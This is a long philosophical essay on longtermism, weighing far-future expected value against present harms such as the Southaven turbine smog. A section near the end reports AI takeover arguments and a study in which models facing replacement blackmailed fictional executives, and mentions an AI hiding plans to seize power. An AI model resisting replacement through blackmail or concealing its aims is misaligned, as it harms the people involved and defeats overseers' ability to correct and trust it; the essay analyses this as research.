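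Curran raises an awkward consequence of her own view in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05 per cent chance of killing a city's ten million people, and a government can either make the city safe or cure one dying man, Donald. Making the city safe saves 5,000 lives in expectation, and most of us would want the government to do that. But the volcano would also kill either everyone or no one, so Curran's reasoning seems to favour curing Donald. She answers that governments should be judged on whole programmes. A government that guards against many natural disasters can reasonably expect to save somebody eventually, even if this volcano never erupts.

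That answer helps longtermists more than Curran suggests. A programme covering AI, pandemics and nuclear war might also have a reasonable chance of preventing some disaster. And if AI safety research cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, everyone alive would face one percentage point less risk, which is as large a benefit as many ordinary medical treatments offer. Her argument works best against projects that only minutely shift the odds for people in the remote future, and she says it would not apply where we can affect the far future with high probability.

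Greaves and MacAskill object that limits on adding up small claims would wrongly excuse people from some duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or someone deciding whether to vote, could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other particular person. Greaves and MacAskill say that people clearly have a duty to act in at least some such cases. They concede in a footnote that their examples may differ in a relevant way, because none involves passing up a chance to save many identified people. Heikkinen argues that longtermists would do better to challenge such limits directly than to try to accommodate them. Curran accepts that her argument could count against the limits instead of against longtermism, and suspects that no moral theory can satisfy all our convictions here.

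The limits make a large difference in Southaven. The first calculation about the turbines used invented figures of 10 deaths against an extra one-in-ten-billion chance of a trillion lives. If 50,000 people live close enough to breathe the smog, each runs a one-in-5,000 risk of dying from it. Each possible future person gains a one-in-ten-billion chance of existing. Even if we grant that existing is a benefit, a neighbour's claim is two million times as strong as a future person's. Smog also resembles the disease more than the volcano because it harms people separately, so we should expect about ten neighbours to die but not expect the turbines to bring about the trillion lives.

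Critics of AI should be careful with this argument, because it can also excuse harms spread thinly across many people. If a year of data centre emissions killed 80,000 of the world's eight billion people, each person's risk would be one in 100,000. Someone who stood to gain a great deal from cheap electricity would have a stronger individual claim than someone facing that risk. To object to the emissions, we have to consider the deaths we can reasonably expect, not only each person's small risk.

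### What if every distant harm counts?

If causing harm is especially bad, it may seem that we should worry about all the harm we cause, including harm we will never hear about. In *The Paralysis Argument*, Andreas Mogensen and MacAskill contend that this leads to an absurd conclusion. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasons against doing harm are weightier than reasons to benefit people.
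2. Almost anything we do causes a great many harms and benefits to later people.
3. We have no reason to expect the benefits to outnumber the harms.
4. The harms therefore count for more, and we should try not to have such effects at all.
5. We can manage this only by doing as little as possible.

A drive to the shops shows why the second premise is plausible. The driver delays a few people by several seconds. One of them conceives a child that night slightly later than they otherwise would have, so a different child is born. That child grows up, drives to the shops and delays other people, and after a few centuries much of the population may be different. Some of these people will cause fatal accidents that would not have happened otherwise, and others will replace people who would have caused fatal accidents.

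If one drive eventually causes 1,000 deaths in this way and prevents 1,000 others, they cancel out for a utilitarian. But someone who gives deaths caused twice the weight of deaths prevented gets 1,000 − 2 × 1,000 = −1,000, which is far too great a loss for a pint of milk to justify. If the driver had stayed home, people would still have died in accidents, but the driver would only have allowed those deaths, not caused them.

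Mogensen and MacAskill don't think we should stay in bed to avoid causing harm. They think the most promising response is to accept, in practice, a very demanding duty to benefit people, with a focus on the long term. If someone's work could be expected to save three people for every one it killed, its benefits would outweigh its harms even if the harms counted double. The constraint against harm seemed to be the main obstacle to sacrificing people for the far future, but on this view it would be a reason to devote one's life to the far future.

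It is easier to believe that the argument counts harms in the wrong way. In *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, the philosopher Charlotte Unruh (2020) defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm in long-term cases and argues that it can guide real decisions. Her account of harm partly compares how someone fares with how they fared before, instead of with how they would otherwise have fared. This helps with climate change, because a woman whose health fails in a heatwave in 2200 is worse off than before it, even if a different energy policy would have meant she was never born. *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences* (Unruh, 2023) addresses the Paralysis Argument itself.

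Anyone who defends the constraint needs to explain why it forbids the smog but allows a drive to the shops. One explanation is that we know the smog from the turbines makes the neighbours' prospects worse. The drive, as far as the driver can tell, is as likely to save any particular future person as to kill them, so it leaves their prospects unchanged. A constraint against worsening people's prospects would therefore allow the drive.

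This explanation has a problem. Suppose a man presses a button that kills one stranger and saves another, with a coin toss deciding which is which. Before the coin lands, pressing the button makes neither stranger's prospects worse, but he still seems to have killed somebody. Perhaps the difference is that his victim dies by a short route that he controls, whereas the shopper's victims die only after countless choices by other people. Wherever we draw the line between these cases, a company whose exhaust enters a child's bedroom is on the button-presser's side, so it can't excuse the exhaust by saying that everything anyone does will eventually harm someone.

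### The living and the promised future

The Russian socialist Alexander Herzen watched the revolutions of 1848 fail, and asked in *From the Other Shore* whether the people of his day should be caryatids, carved figures holding up a floor for others to dance on some day. He thought that an infinitely distant goal was a trap, and that a goal should at least give workers their wages or some pleasure in their work. If progress never ends, every generation works for the next and none enjoys the result. A civilisation that always has another galaxy to settle would have the same problem.

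Karl Popper argued in his 1947 lecture *Utopia and Violence* that no generation's misery may serve as a mere means to the happiness of later ones. Every generation is transient, so none matters less for that reason. He advised politicians to fight concrete evils such as hunger and disease instead of pursuing an ideal society. People can largely agree on which evils are intolerable, but those who disagree about the ideal society may have no way to settle it except force.

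Isaiah Berlin saw that the size of the promised good was part of the danger. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he wrote that if a policy would make humanity just and happy for ever, no sacrifice could be too great, and a leader who believes in it will harm any number of people to achieve it. The harm continues, but the promised society never arrives. The same reasoning underlies the calculation in which killing ten thousand people hardly affects the answer.

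The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer applied this history to longtermism in his 2021 essay *The Hinge of History*. He warned that looking at current problems through the lens of existential risk can "shrink those problems to almost nothing" and justify almost anything that improves our odds of spreading beyond the Earth. Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes by Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history, and the Nazis justified theirs by the goal of a thousand-year Reich. Singer did not suggest that today's longtermists would tolerate atrocities, but he added that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise people in his name. He still wanted to reduce the risk of extinction, preferably by means that also help people now and in the near future.

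Longtermists can fairly reply that the abuse of an idea does not refute it. Governments once sterilised people in the name of genetics, and genetics is still true. Stalin's crimes are not evidence about whether future people's lives matter. Most of what longtermists propose, such as looking for asteroids and preparing for pandemics, requires no victims. Popper's advice supports these projects, since a plague is a concrete evil, but it counts much more against people who promise a sentient sun.

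History does provide evidence about our judgement. Suppose that 20 movements have demanded that living people suffer for a glorious future, and that only one was right that the suffering was necessary. The leader of the next such movement may feel certain, but so did the leaders of the 19 that were wrong, so the feeling is hardly evidence. Without some better reason, the leader should put the chance of being right at around 5 per cent. Leaders should be even more doubtful if they stand to gain from the sacrifice, as Lenin gained power and as SpaceX's shareholders would gain from cheap, fast electricity.

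### Harms that AI must cause and harms it need not

We can condemn a harm that anyone could have avoided without giving anything up, even if we don't know how strong side constraints are. Neither a utilitarian nor Nozick would have reason to defend the months Angela Lipps spent in jail.

Constraints make a difference when avoiding the harm is expensive. A utilitarian might tell the company to skip pollution controls that cost more than the damage they prevent. Someone who believes in constraints thinks the company should usually pay for them anyway, or go without the turbines, because it has no right to damage the neighbours' lungs.

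Some harm will remain whatever companies do, and hardly anyone who believes in constraints thinks they forbid every risk of harm. Curran discusses a new flight path that would save a great many travellers time but expose the only inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk that a plane will fall on him. She thinks this is justifiable, as most people would. But a risk of one in 5,000 is much larger than the islander's.

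A reasonable standard for larger risks is whether the people exposed would have good reason to accept the arrangement in advance, given what they get out of it. A carefully tested chatbot could meet this standard for most adults, who get a lot of help in return for a small risk, but not for someone whose mania it is likely to feed. Bostrom's freedom tag might meet it if a weapon that could destroy cities were already spreading, because the wearers would be among the people it protected. A power plant could meet it if it kept its neighbours' lights on at a small risk to their health. The Southaven turbines, however, power a chatbot for people all over the world, and the neighbours have already objected.

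The settlement of other galaxies can't help an arrangement pass the test, because everyone now living in Southaven will be dead long before it happens. A company that appeals to it is asking to override its neighbours' claims, which only an emergency can justify. If xAI could show that running these turbines this year would probably prevent human extinction, and that no less harmful option would do the same, it would have an excellent case. The neighbours would be among the people saved, and many of them might well agree.

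## How much weight can uncertain claims about the far future bear?

Someone who defends the turbines on expected-value grounds has to show only that they slightly improve the odds of a large enough future, not that they will probably prevent human extinction. Several philosophers have therefore asked how large a future we should expect and how long the effects of our actions will last. Most of them grant the total view and the use of expected value for the sake of argument, so a believer in cosmic value can't dismiss their objections by rejecting side constraints.

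### Why a dangerous future is worth less

Bostrom's estimates count possible future lives. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad allows for the chance that something kills everyone first. He starts with a simple model from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Suppose that every century of human life has the same value, v, and that every century brings the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r. If it does, it gains v and then faces the same prospects again. The expected value of the future, V, is therefore

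V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, V is 0.8v ÷ 0.2, or 4v. The future is then worth only four centuries of human life, even though the stars will last for billions of years.

Now suppose somebody halves this century's risk to 10 per cent but can't change the risk in later centuries. The future is then worth 0.9 × (v + 4v), or 4.5v, which is a gain of only 0.5v. Removing this century's risk altogether would add only v, because humanity would still face a 20 per cent risk in every later century.

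Half a century of human life is still enormously valuable, and any government that could halve the risk should do so. But very small reductions in risk no longer have astronomical value. In the invented Southaven example, the turbines cause 10 deaths and raise the chance of a trillion extra lives by one in ten billion, a gain of 100 expected lives. If a century contains ten billion lives and the risk is 20 per cent, surviving this century is worth only 5v, or 50 billion lives. The expected gain is then five lives, fewer than the 10 lost, so the turbines do more harm than good.

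Thorstad also considers a case in which civilisation expands and the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5 times the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent per century, but about five million times that value if the risk is 0.02 per cent. The argument from a vast future is therefore strongest for people who think humanity is fairly safe, whereas many longtermists think the risk is high.

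### Will the danger pass?

Those longtermists can reply that the risk is high now but will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned restraint. The table shows what Thorstad's formula gives for a risk of 20 per cent a century that lasts for a while and then drops.

| Value of halving this century's risk | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
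|---|---|---|---|
| Danger lasts 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| Danger lasts 10 centuries | 2v | 14v | 135v |
| Danger lasts 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

So the reply works only if the danger is short and almost no risk remains afterwards. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. Someone who faces that risk for one weekend should spend heavily on surviving it, but someone who faces it for a year will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

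Musk has argued that settling several planets would make humanity safer because it would be harder to wipe out. That would help with asteroids, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, a tiny part of his one-in-six estimate for total existential risk. He attributes most of the rest to engineered diseases and AI. Thorstad doubts that a few Martian colonists would stop a superintelligent machine in control of the Earth.

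Leopold Aschenbrenner has a better argument, from economics. As people get richer, another holiday or car adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should spend more on safety. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a forum post on Thorstad's argument, similarly expects richer and smarter people to put more and more resources towards not dying. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument among the best available, but objects that new technology causes most of the risk, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Each country would also rather let the others pay for the world's safety.

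He sets aside the reason that matters most here, which is that AI might end the danger by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every risk. This could work, but an authority that kept the risk near zero for millions of years would have to be almost impossible to remove, so if its values were bad, they would be locked in.

MacAskill, though a longtermist, doubts that we live at such a special time. He argued that, before we look at any evidence, the chance that we are among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion if a trillion trillion people are still to come. Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replies that this assumes all those people will exist, which is in doubt if extinction threatens. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the 7.7 billion people he counts as alive are the last. The chance of being among the top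 million is then at least 0.1 ÷ 7,700, or about one in 77,000. This is a good answer to MacAskill, but it gives no reason to think the risk will fall.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the time of perils would, on many assumptions, restore the astronomical value. For example, if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a billion, halving this century's risk would be worth 80 million v. A one-in-a-million chance of that is still worth 80v. Thorstad calls his approach "shedding zeroes" because he isn't looking for a single objection that defeats longtermism.

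### Mistakes in the moral mathematics

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) lowers estimates of the value of reducing existential risk by further orders of magnitude. The mistakes are to treat the risk over the whole future as something we control, to ignore dangers other than the one we are working on, and to assume that people will fill all the space available.

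Bostrom made the first of these when he valued reducing risk by one millionth of one percentage point at a hundred million lives. For humanity to have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting the billion years he imagined, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. That is about a hundred thousand times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. Bostrom's figure is reasonable if later centuries are safe anyway, so this objection also depends on whether the danger passes.

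Thorstad uses a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie as an example of a calculation that ignores other dangers. They estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by one per cent. On their highest estimates of that risk, this would save a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5, because they assumed that a population of ten billion would last for a million years if no such catastrophe occurred. When Thorstad includes a total extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200. If the spending also reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000. By comparison, good global health programmes save a year of life for about $100.

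Humanity may never fill the space available to it. Women had about five children each on average in 1965 and about 2.3 in 2022, and a population shrinks if the average stays below about two. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. They assume that customs will stay much the same for many centuries, which is a bold claim about the far future, but hardly bolder than assuming that people will fill the galaxy.

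Digital minds might escape this limit, because their makers could program them to multiply. Thorstad notes that people who value huge populations might then want to protect digital minds even at the expense of human well-being, and he leaves readers to judge this conclusion. Successionists may gladly accept it, but their estimates of future value would then depend on whether such minds are conscious.

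### How long our influence lasts

Even if humanity survives for a very long time, what we do now may stop mattering. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. A public health programme gives people 10,000 more years of healthy life in total. Research on preventing extinction slightly raises the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists in a thousand years.

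Tarsney estimates the size of that improvement by supposing that humanity could raise the chance by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He thinks this figure is much too low, but uses it to test whether longtermism holds up under unfavourable assumptions.

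The benefit then lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. A war might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place, so saving humanity made less difference than it seemed to. If such events happen at an average rate of λ a year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−λt). At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, the research has a 37 per cent chance of still mattering after 10,000 years, but only about a one-in-20,000 chance after 100,000.

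In outline, Tarsney's model is

expected benefit = p × ∫ V(t) e^(−λt) dt,

where p is the improvement in the odds and V(t) is the value of civilisation in year t. If humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion years of healthy life each year, this comes to roughly 0.00012 ÷ λ. The research beats the health programme only if λ is below about 0.000000012, or one such event every 83 million years. That is very demanding.

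The case for the research is much easier to make if our descendants settle space. If they spread out at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars they reach grows with the cube of time, and the research is the better choice as long as these events happen less than once in about 7,400 years. Thorstad thinks settlers would stop to fill each planet before moving on. If that took a thousand years per planet, the events would have to be nearly ten times as rare.

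Tarsney then accounts for uncertainty about which of these futures is right. He gives space settlement a probability of at least one in a thousand and, if it happens, gives a one-in-a-thousand probability to a future so stable that these events come no more than once in a million years. The combined probability is only one in a million, but it makes the research about 47 times as valuable as the health programme. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that settlers use whole stars to power happy simulated minds raises the ratio to about 160 billion.

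His conclusion is therefore mixed. Longtermism survives if we are willing to act on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. If we aren't, it may depend on claims about the future that are plausible but far from obvious. (One anonymous reviewer of the paper suggested that the probability of the star-powered minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which Tarsney thought overconfident.)

Fading influence weakens the case for the turbines much more than the case for research on extinction. Extinction is permanent unless something replaces us, so preventing it could matter for a very long time. Running turbines without permits gives xAI a lead of perhaps a few months, and most of the effects of that lead may vanish once a rival catches up. A defender of the turbines would have to explain what xAI could do in those months that nobody could later undo.

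### Not knowing whether an act helps

A lasting effect is worth having only if it is good, and often we can't tell whether it is. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that this uncertainty is harmless in some cases and a problem in others.

Her harmless case is helping an old woman across the road. Like the drive to the shops, this changes who is born later, and might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century. But not helping her might lead to one just as easily. Each such story has an equally plausible opposite, so we should give the two equal probability. They then cancel, and we can decide on the basis of the woman's safety.

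Giving people bed nets is the harder case. Saving children from malaria also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be bad and that it would be good. These arguments rest on different evidence and are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to assume they cancel out. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that her distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than she believes.

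A data centre built today looks like a case of complex cluelessness. It could give researchers the computing power to find cures sooner. It could also frighten rival companies into cutting their safety tests, speeding up a dangerous race. Or it could do neither, because the rivals would have made the same discoveries and mistakes at about the same time anyway. There is some evidence for each possibility, but no agreed way to weigh them.

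Greaves considers whether people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose reasonable estimates of the data centre's effect on humanity's chance of survival run from a gain of two in a billion to a loss of three in a billion. If survival is worth 50 billion lives, the expected effect is between 100 lives gained and 150 lost. Subtracting ten deaths from pollution shifts the range to between 90 gained and 160 lost, so it's still unclear whether building the data centre is the better option.

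Greaves discusses a rule under which an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate in the range. Under that rule, both building the data centre and not building it would be permissible. Under a stricter rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so neither option would be permissible. Cluelessness therefore doesn't prove that building the data centre is wrong. But the most its owner can conclude from the far future is that both options are permissible, and a company needs a better reason than that to pollute its neighbours' air.

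Greaves grants that a sceptic may be right that we should just settle on our best guess. Two sensible people with the same evidence could then reach opposite guesses about the data centre. xAI could act on its guess with its own money, but it is much less clear why a family in Southaven should bear the risk of that guess being wrong.

Filters for the turbines are an easier case. If xAI can fit them without delay, nobody has much reason to think that removing nitrogen oxides from the exhaust will make the next million years go worse. For any strange story in which the filters lead to disaster, there is a matching one in which the smog does. These distant effects cancel, as they do for the woman at the roadside, so the decision depends on the harm to the neighbours' lungs.

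Many longtermists hope to avoid cluelessness by working on extinction, since we can identify some of the threats and be fairly confident that preventing them is good. Thorstad thinks they still face cluelessness in another form, because if experts left three important factors out of their calculations, they have probably left out others, and nobody knows in which direction those would change the results.

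### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Tarsney's result leaves open whether to act on probabilities as small as one in a million or one in a trillion. Ignoring them is harder to defend than it may seem, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) explain in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*.

You are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999. That seems an excellent deal, so you accept, and you also accept his next offer of 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each new ticket is worth ten times as many years and is only 0.1 per cent less likely to work. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is worth 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and you die that night.

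Every exchange looked like an improvement, but the last ticket seems far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value risky prospects must accept one of three unattractive views:

- **Recklessness:** a big enough prize is worth giving up any certain good, however tiny the chance of winning. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in the chance of getting it.
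- **Non-transitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The difficulty with timidity, though it sounds like common sense, is deciding which chances are small enough to ignore. Suppose we ignore all chances below one in a million. We might then make a great sacrifice for a ticket with a chance just above that line but give up nothing for one just below it, even if the second ticket offered a trillion times as many years of life.

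Another way to be timid is to say that value has a ceiling, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. This avoids a sharp line, but it makes our choices depend strangely on distant events. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, a risky attempt to save a million people may be worthwhile in a nearly empty universe but hardly worthwhile if a trillion happy creatures live in another galaxy. Beckstead and Thomas point out that even events in the remote past, which we can't affect, could change which option is best.

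The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects it must give up either transitivity or a very weak principle about trading a little probability for a much better outcome. They must also sometimes make judgements they know they would reject if they learned more. I find this a strong case against the view that fanaticism is simply a mistake in reasoning.

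But fanaticism also has strange results. A reckless theory ranks even a tiny chance of an infinite good above every finite good. On such a theory, we should give our money to somebody who promises infinite bliss for machine minds rather than to a hospital with a cure for cancer, unless we are completely certain that the promise is false.

Accepting fanaticism would not do much to justify the Southaven turbines either, because Beckstead and Thomas's paradox also applies to bad outcomes. A fanatic has to weigh a tiny chance of galaxies full of suffering minds against a tiny chance of galaxies full of happy ones, and nobody has evidence about which chance is larger.

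Tarsney suggests measuring how far a decision depends on extreme possibilities. We remove the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and see how much we have to remove before the ranking changes. On his pessimistic figures, the case for the research on extinction might depend on outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. On more optimistic figures, we might have to remove outcomes with a combined probability of 10⁻⁸ or more before the health programme ranked higher. Better evidence could therefore make longtermism much less fanatical, even if philosophers never solve the paradox.

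### What recent AI progress changes

We now have some of that evidence. By late 2026, AI systems can carry out long technical projects with little supervision and solve research problems that experts could not. Anyone who dismissed very capable AI as fantasy should reconsider that view and any objection to the argument from a vast future that relied on it.

Progress of this kind is much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument. An AI that is good at engineering might design a better starship, so settling other galaxies has probably become somewhat more likely. But the ship would still have to survive hitting dust at a tenth of the speed of light, and somebody would have to want to send it. Success at mathematics doesn't establish that a machine has experiences. Rapid progress at several companies also makes it less likely that any one data centre is essential to the outcome.

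In Thorstad's simple model, if capable AI raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 20 per cent in every century, the expected value of the future falls from 9v to 4v. If AI also ends the danger, the value could rise enormously. That depends on whether people can control very capable AI, or at least trust it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the main argument for thinking that they may fail. In shortened form, it says that by 2070:

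1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build agents with the aims we intend than agents that lack those aims but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of these misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

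Recent progress supports the first two premises. The third and fourth are based on the idea that agents with almost any goal will seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026) disputes this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. For a catastrophe to happen, AI agents must want power so much, and care so little about everything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

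People who believe in the danger often point to systems that learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad answers that such systems were very simple, whereas language models understand a great deal about what people want. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

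A serious reply is that an AI can know what is right without doing it. Thorstad himself mentions that an AI planning to take power would have every reason to hide its plan, so a reassuring answer in a chat is weak evidence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested behaviour more directly by giving 16 models from several developers control of email accounts in fictional companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their assigned goals, many of them resorted to blackmail in at least some trials, and some did so after writing that it was unethical. Although the situations were artificial, with few ways out, and blackmailing a fictional executive is much less serious than taking over the world, the models' moral understanding did not reliably restrain them.

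The argument also doesn't need most AI agents to be dangerous. Carlsmith's fourth premise is about "some" misaligned systems, and if companies run millions of agents, a single ruthless and sufficiently capable one might be enough. Thorstad has shown that a popular argument for expecting catastrophe has a gap, which should make people less confident that a takeover is coming. But the gap doesn't show that the risk is negligible, and Greaves and MacAskill's case for AI safety spending assumed only a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe this century.

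An accelerationist might still cite Thorstad's 2026 paper as a reason not to slow down, since delay does less to protect us if AI takeover is unlikely. But his earlier papers give us reason to doubt that civilisation will last long enough to fill the galaxy, which makes the expected benefit of hurrying much smaller. Someone who accepts both parts of his work should therefore give more weight to the people breathing the smog in Southaven.

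## Does concern for the far future draw attention from present harms?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. Its first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the 2021 paper on the environmental costs and biases of language models. Four of that paper's authors objected to the letter within days.

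In their reply to the letter calling for an AI pause, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) called longtermism a dangerous ideology that ignored the harm AI systems were already doing. They complained that the letter did not address companies' exploitation of workers and theft of data, the flood of synthetic media, or the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wanted to give a say to the people most affected, such as migrants who face automated border controls and workers traumatised by filtering AI output. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the reply, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

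The institute denied ignoring those harms, and it listed discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage among them in its published answers to common questions. The two sides agreed on more than their language suggests, since both the letter and the reply called for ways to identify synthetic media and for developers to be liable for the harm their systems cause.

Critics of longtermism have since made claims about where its ideas came from, whose interests they serve, how much money and attention they take up, and whether they are morally sound. These claims need different evidence, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about another.

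### The family tree

In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres set out the history of seven overlapping movements, which they call TESCREAL, an acronym of the movements' names. Transhumanists want technology to enhance people. Extropians and cosmists look forward to new kinds of mind settling space, and singularitarians expect superhuman intelligence fairly soon. The other three are rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky and tries to reason better; effective altruists, who try to do the most good with their money and time; and longtermists.

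Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises the paper's argument that all seven ideologies are closely linked to transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, adds in its own *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread in the movement to build AGI.

Some of this history is easy to document. In a lecture of March 2026, which Public Seminar published, the philosopher Alice Crary recounts that Bostrom found like-minded people on the Extropians' mailing list as a graduate student. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and then reworked its ideas for academic philosophers. In 2022 Musk called Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* "likely the most important paper ever written". (That paper's advice was to put safety far ahead of speed.)

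Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but they both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars, much as Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. A good counterexample is the transhumanist who wrote *Against Contractionism* for Mindplex. He rejects longtermism and wants technology to improve the lives of people living today.

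Where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, which statisticians rightly still use. But a belief's history can help us decide where to look for mistakes. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023), Crary points to a 2013 thesis in which Nick Beckstead argued that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more for humanity's future than saving one in a poor country, because people in rich countries are more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health should generally put worse-off countries first.

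A person can reach the thesis's original conclusion without being prejudiced. Anyone who ranks present lives by their effects on the far future will tend to rank an engineer at Colossus 2 above a retired neighbour who breathes its smog. That is a reason to distrust the ranking, whether or not any eugenicist ever endorsed it.

### Does talk of doom suit the companies?

Gebru and Torres also argue that fear of a future catastrophe helps the companies building AI. As Jaiswal explains, a company that presents AGI as a safety problem can describe itself as humanity's protector while it sells unsafe products and gathers power. Mitchell thought the pause letter's narrative benefited the Future of Life Institute's supporters.

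Musk is the easiest signatory to suspect of self-interest, because he signed the letter in the same month that he registered xAI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Musk had no part in drafting it and called the idea that Musk was trying to slow his competitors "quite hilarious", though that would be an ordinary motive for a businessman. Most of the other signatories had no AI company to protect, so the same suspicion doesn't apply to them.

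Companies that want to avoid regulation don't usually tell the public that their product might kill everyone. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that tobacco and energy firms played down the dangers of their products. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute.) The paper also mentions a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. A company that hoped to profit from fear would have less reason to silence its staff.

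A subtler strategy is for companies to welcome rules for machines that don't exist yet while resisting rules for the ones they already sell. Swoboda and colleagues accept that this could distract people, but find little evidence that companies do it consistently. The court cases in Southaven and over ChatGPT don't provide that evidence either, because xAI and OpenAI relied on the usual arguments about standing, causation and misuse and didn't appeal to humanity's future.

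### Crary's objection to the method

Crary's moral objection is to assessing the world from no particular position, as if an observer outside history could add up well-being. This objection doesn't depend on longtermists' wealth or sincerity. In her view, the method hides injustice, because we can't recognise an injustice without knowing who did what to whom and how the situation came about. A count of asthma cases doesn't show that Boxtown residents had already fought one set of turbines before the next went up nearby.

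Crary considers effective altruists' reply that nothing stops them from evaluating social movements or using the qualitative methods of sociology and political theory. She answers that their detached viewpoint disqualifies them. This goes too far, because people who campaign against polluters also use numbers, and the NAACP's complaint depends on the tonnage of nitrogen oxides and the makeup of the nearby population. But she is right that we can't tell from a total alone who bears the harm or why, and longtermist calculations rarely contain anything except totals.

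Crary's best example is climate change. Ord and MacAskill rank it below AI and engineered diseases because it is less likely to end humanity, and MacAskill's "best guess" is that some people would survive even 15 degrees of warming. Crary finds it outrageous to ask whether warming will cause extinction or "only" kill billions. Brennan replies that if governments took seriously Ord's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance that climate change destroys humanity, it would justify far more drastic action than most of them contemplate. Brennan argues that longtermists put AI first because they think it is more dangerous still, so the dispute is about facts, and philosophy "doesn't really enter into it".

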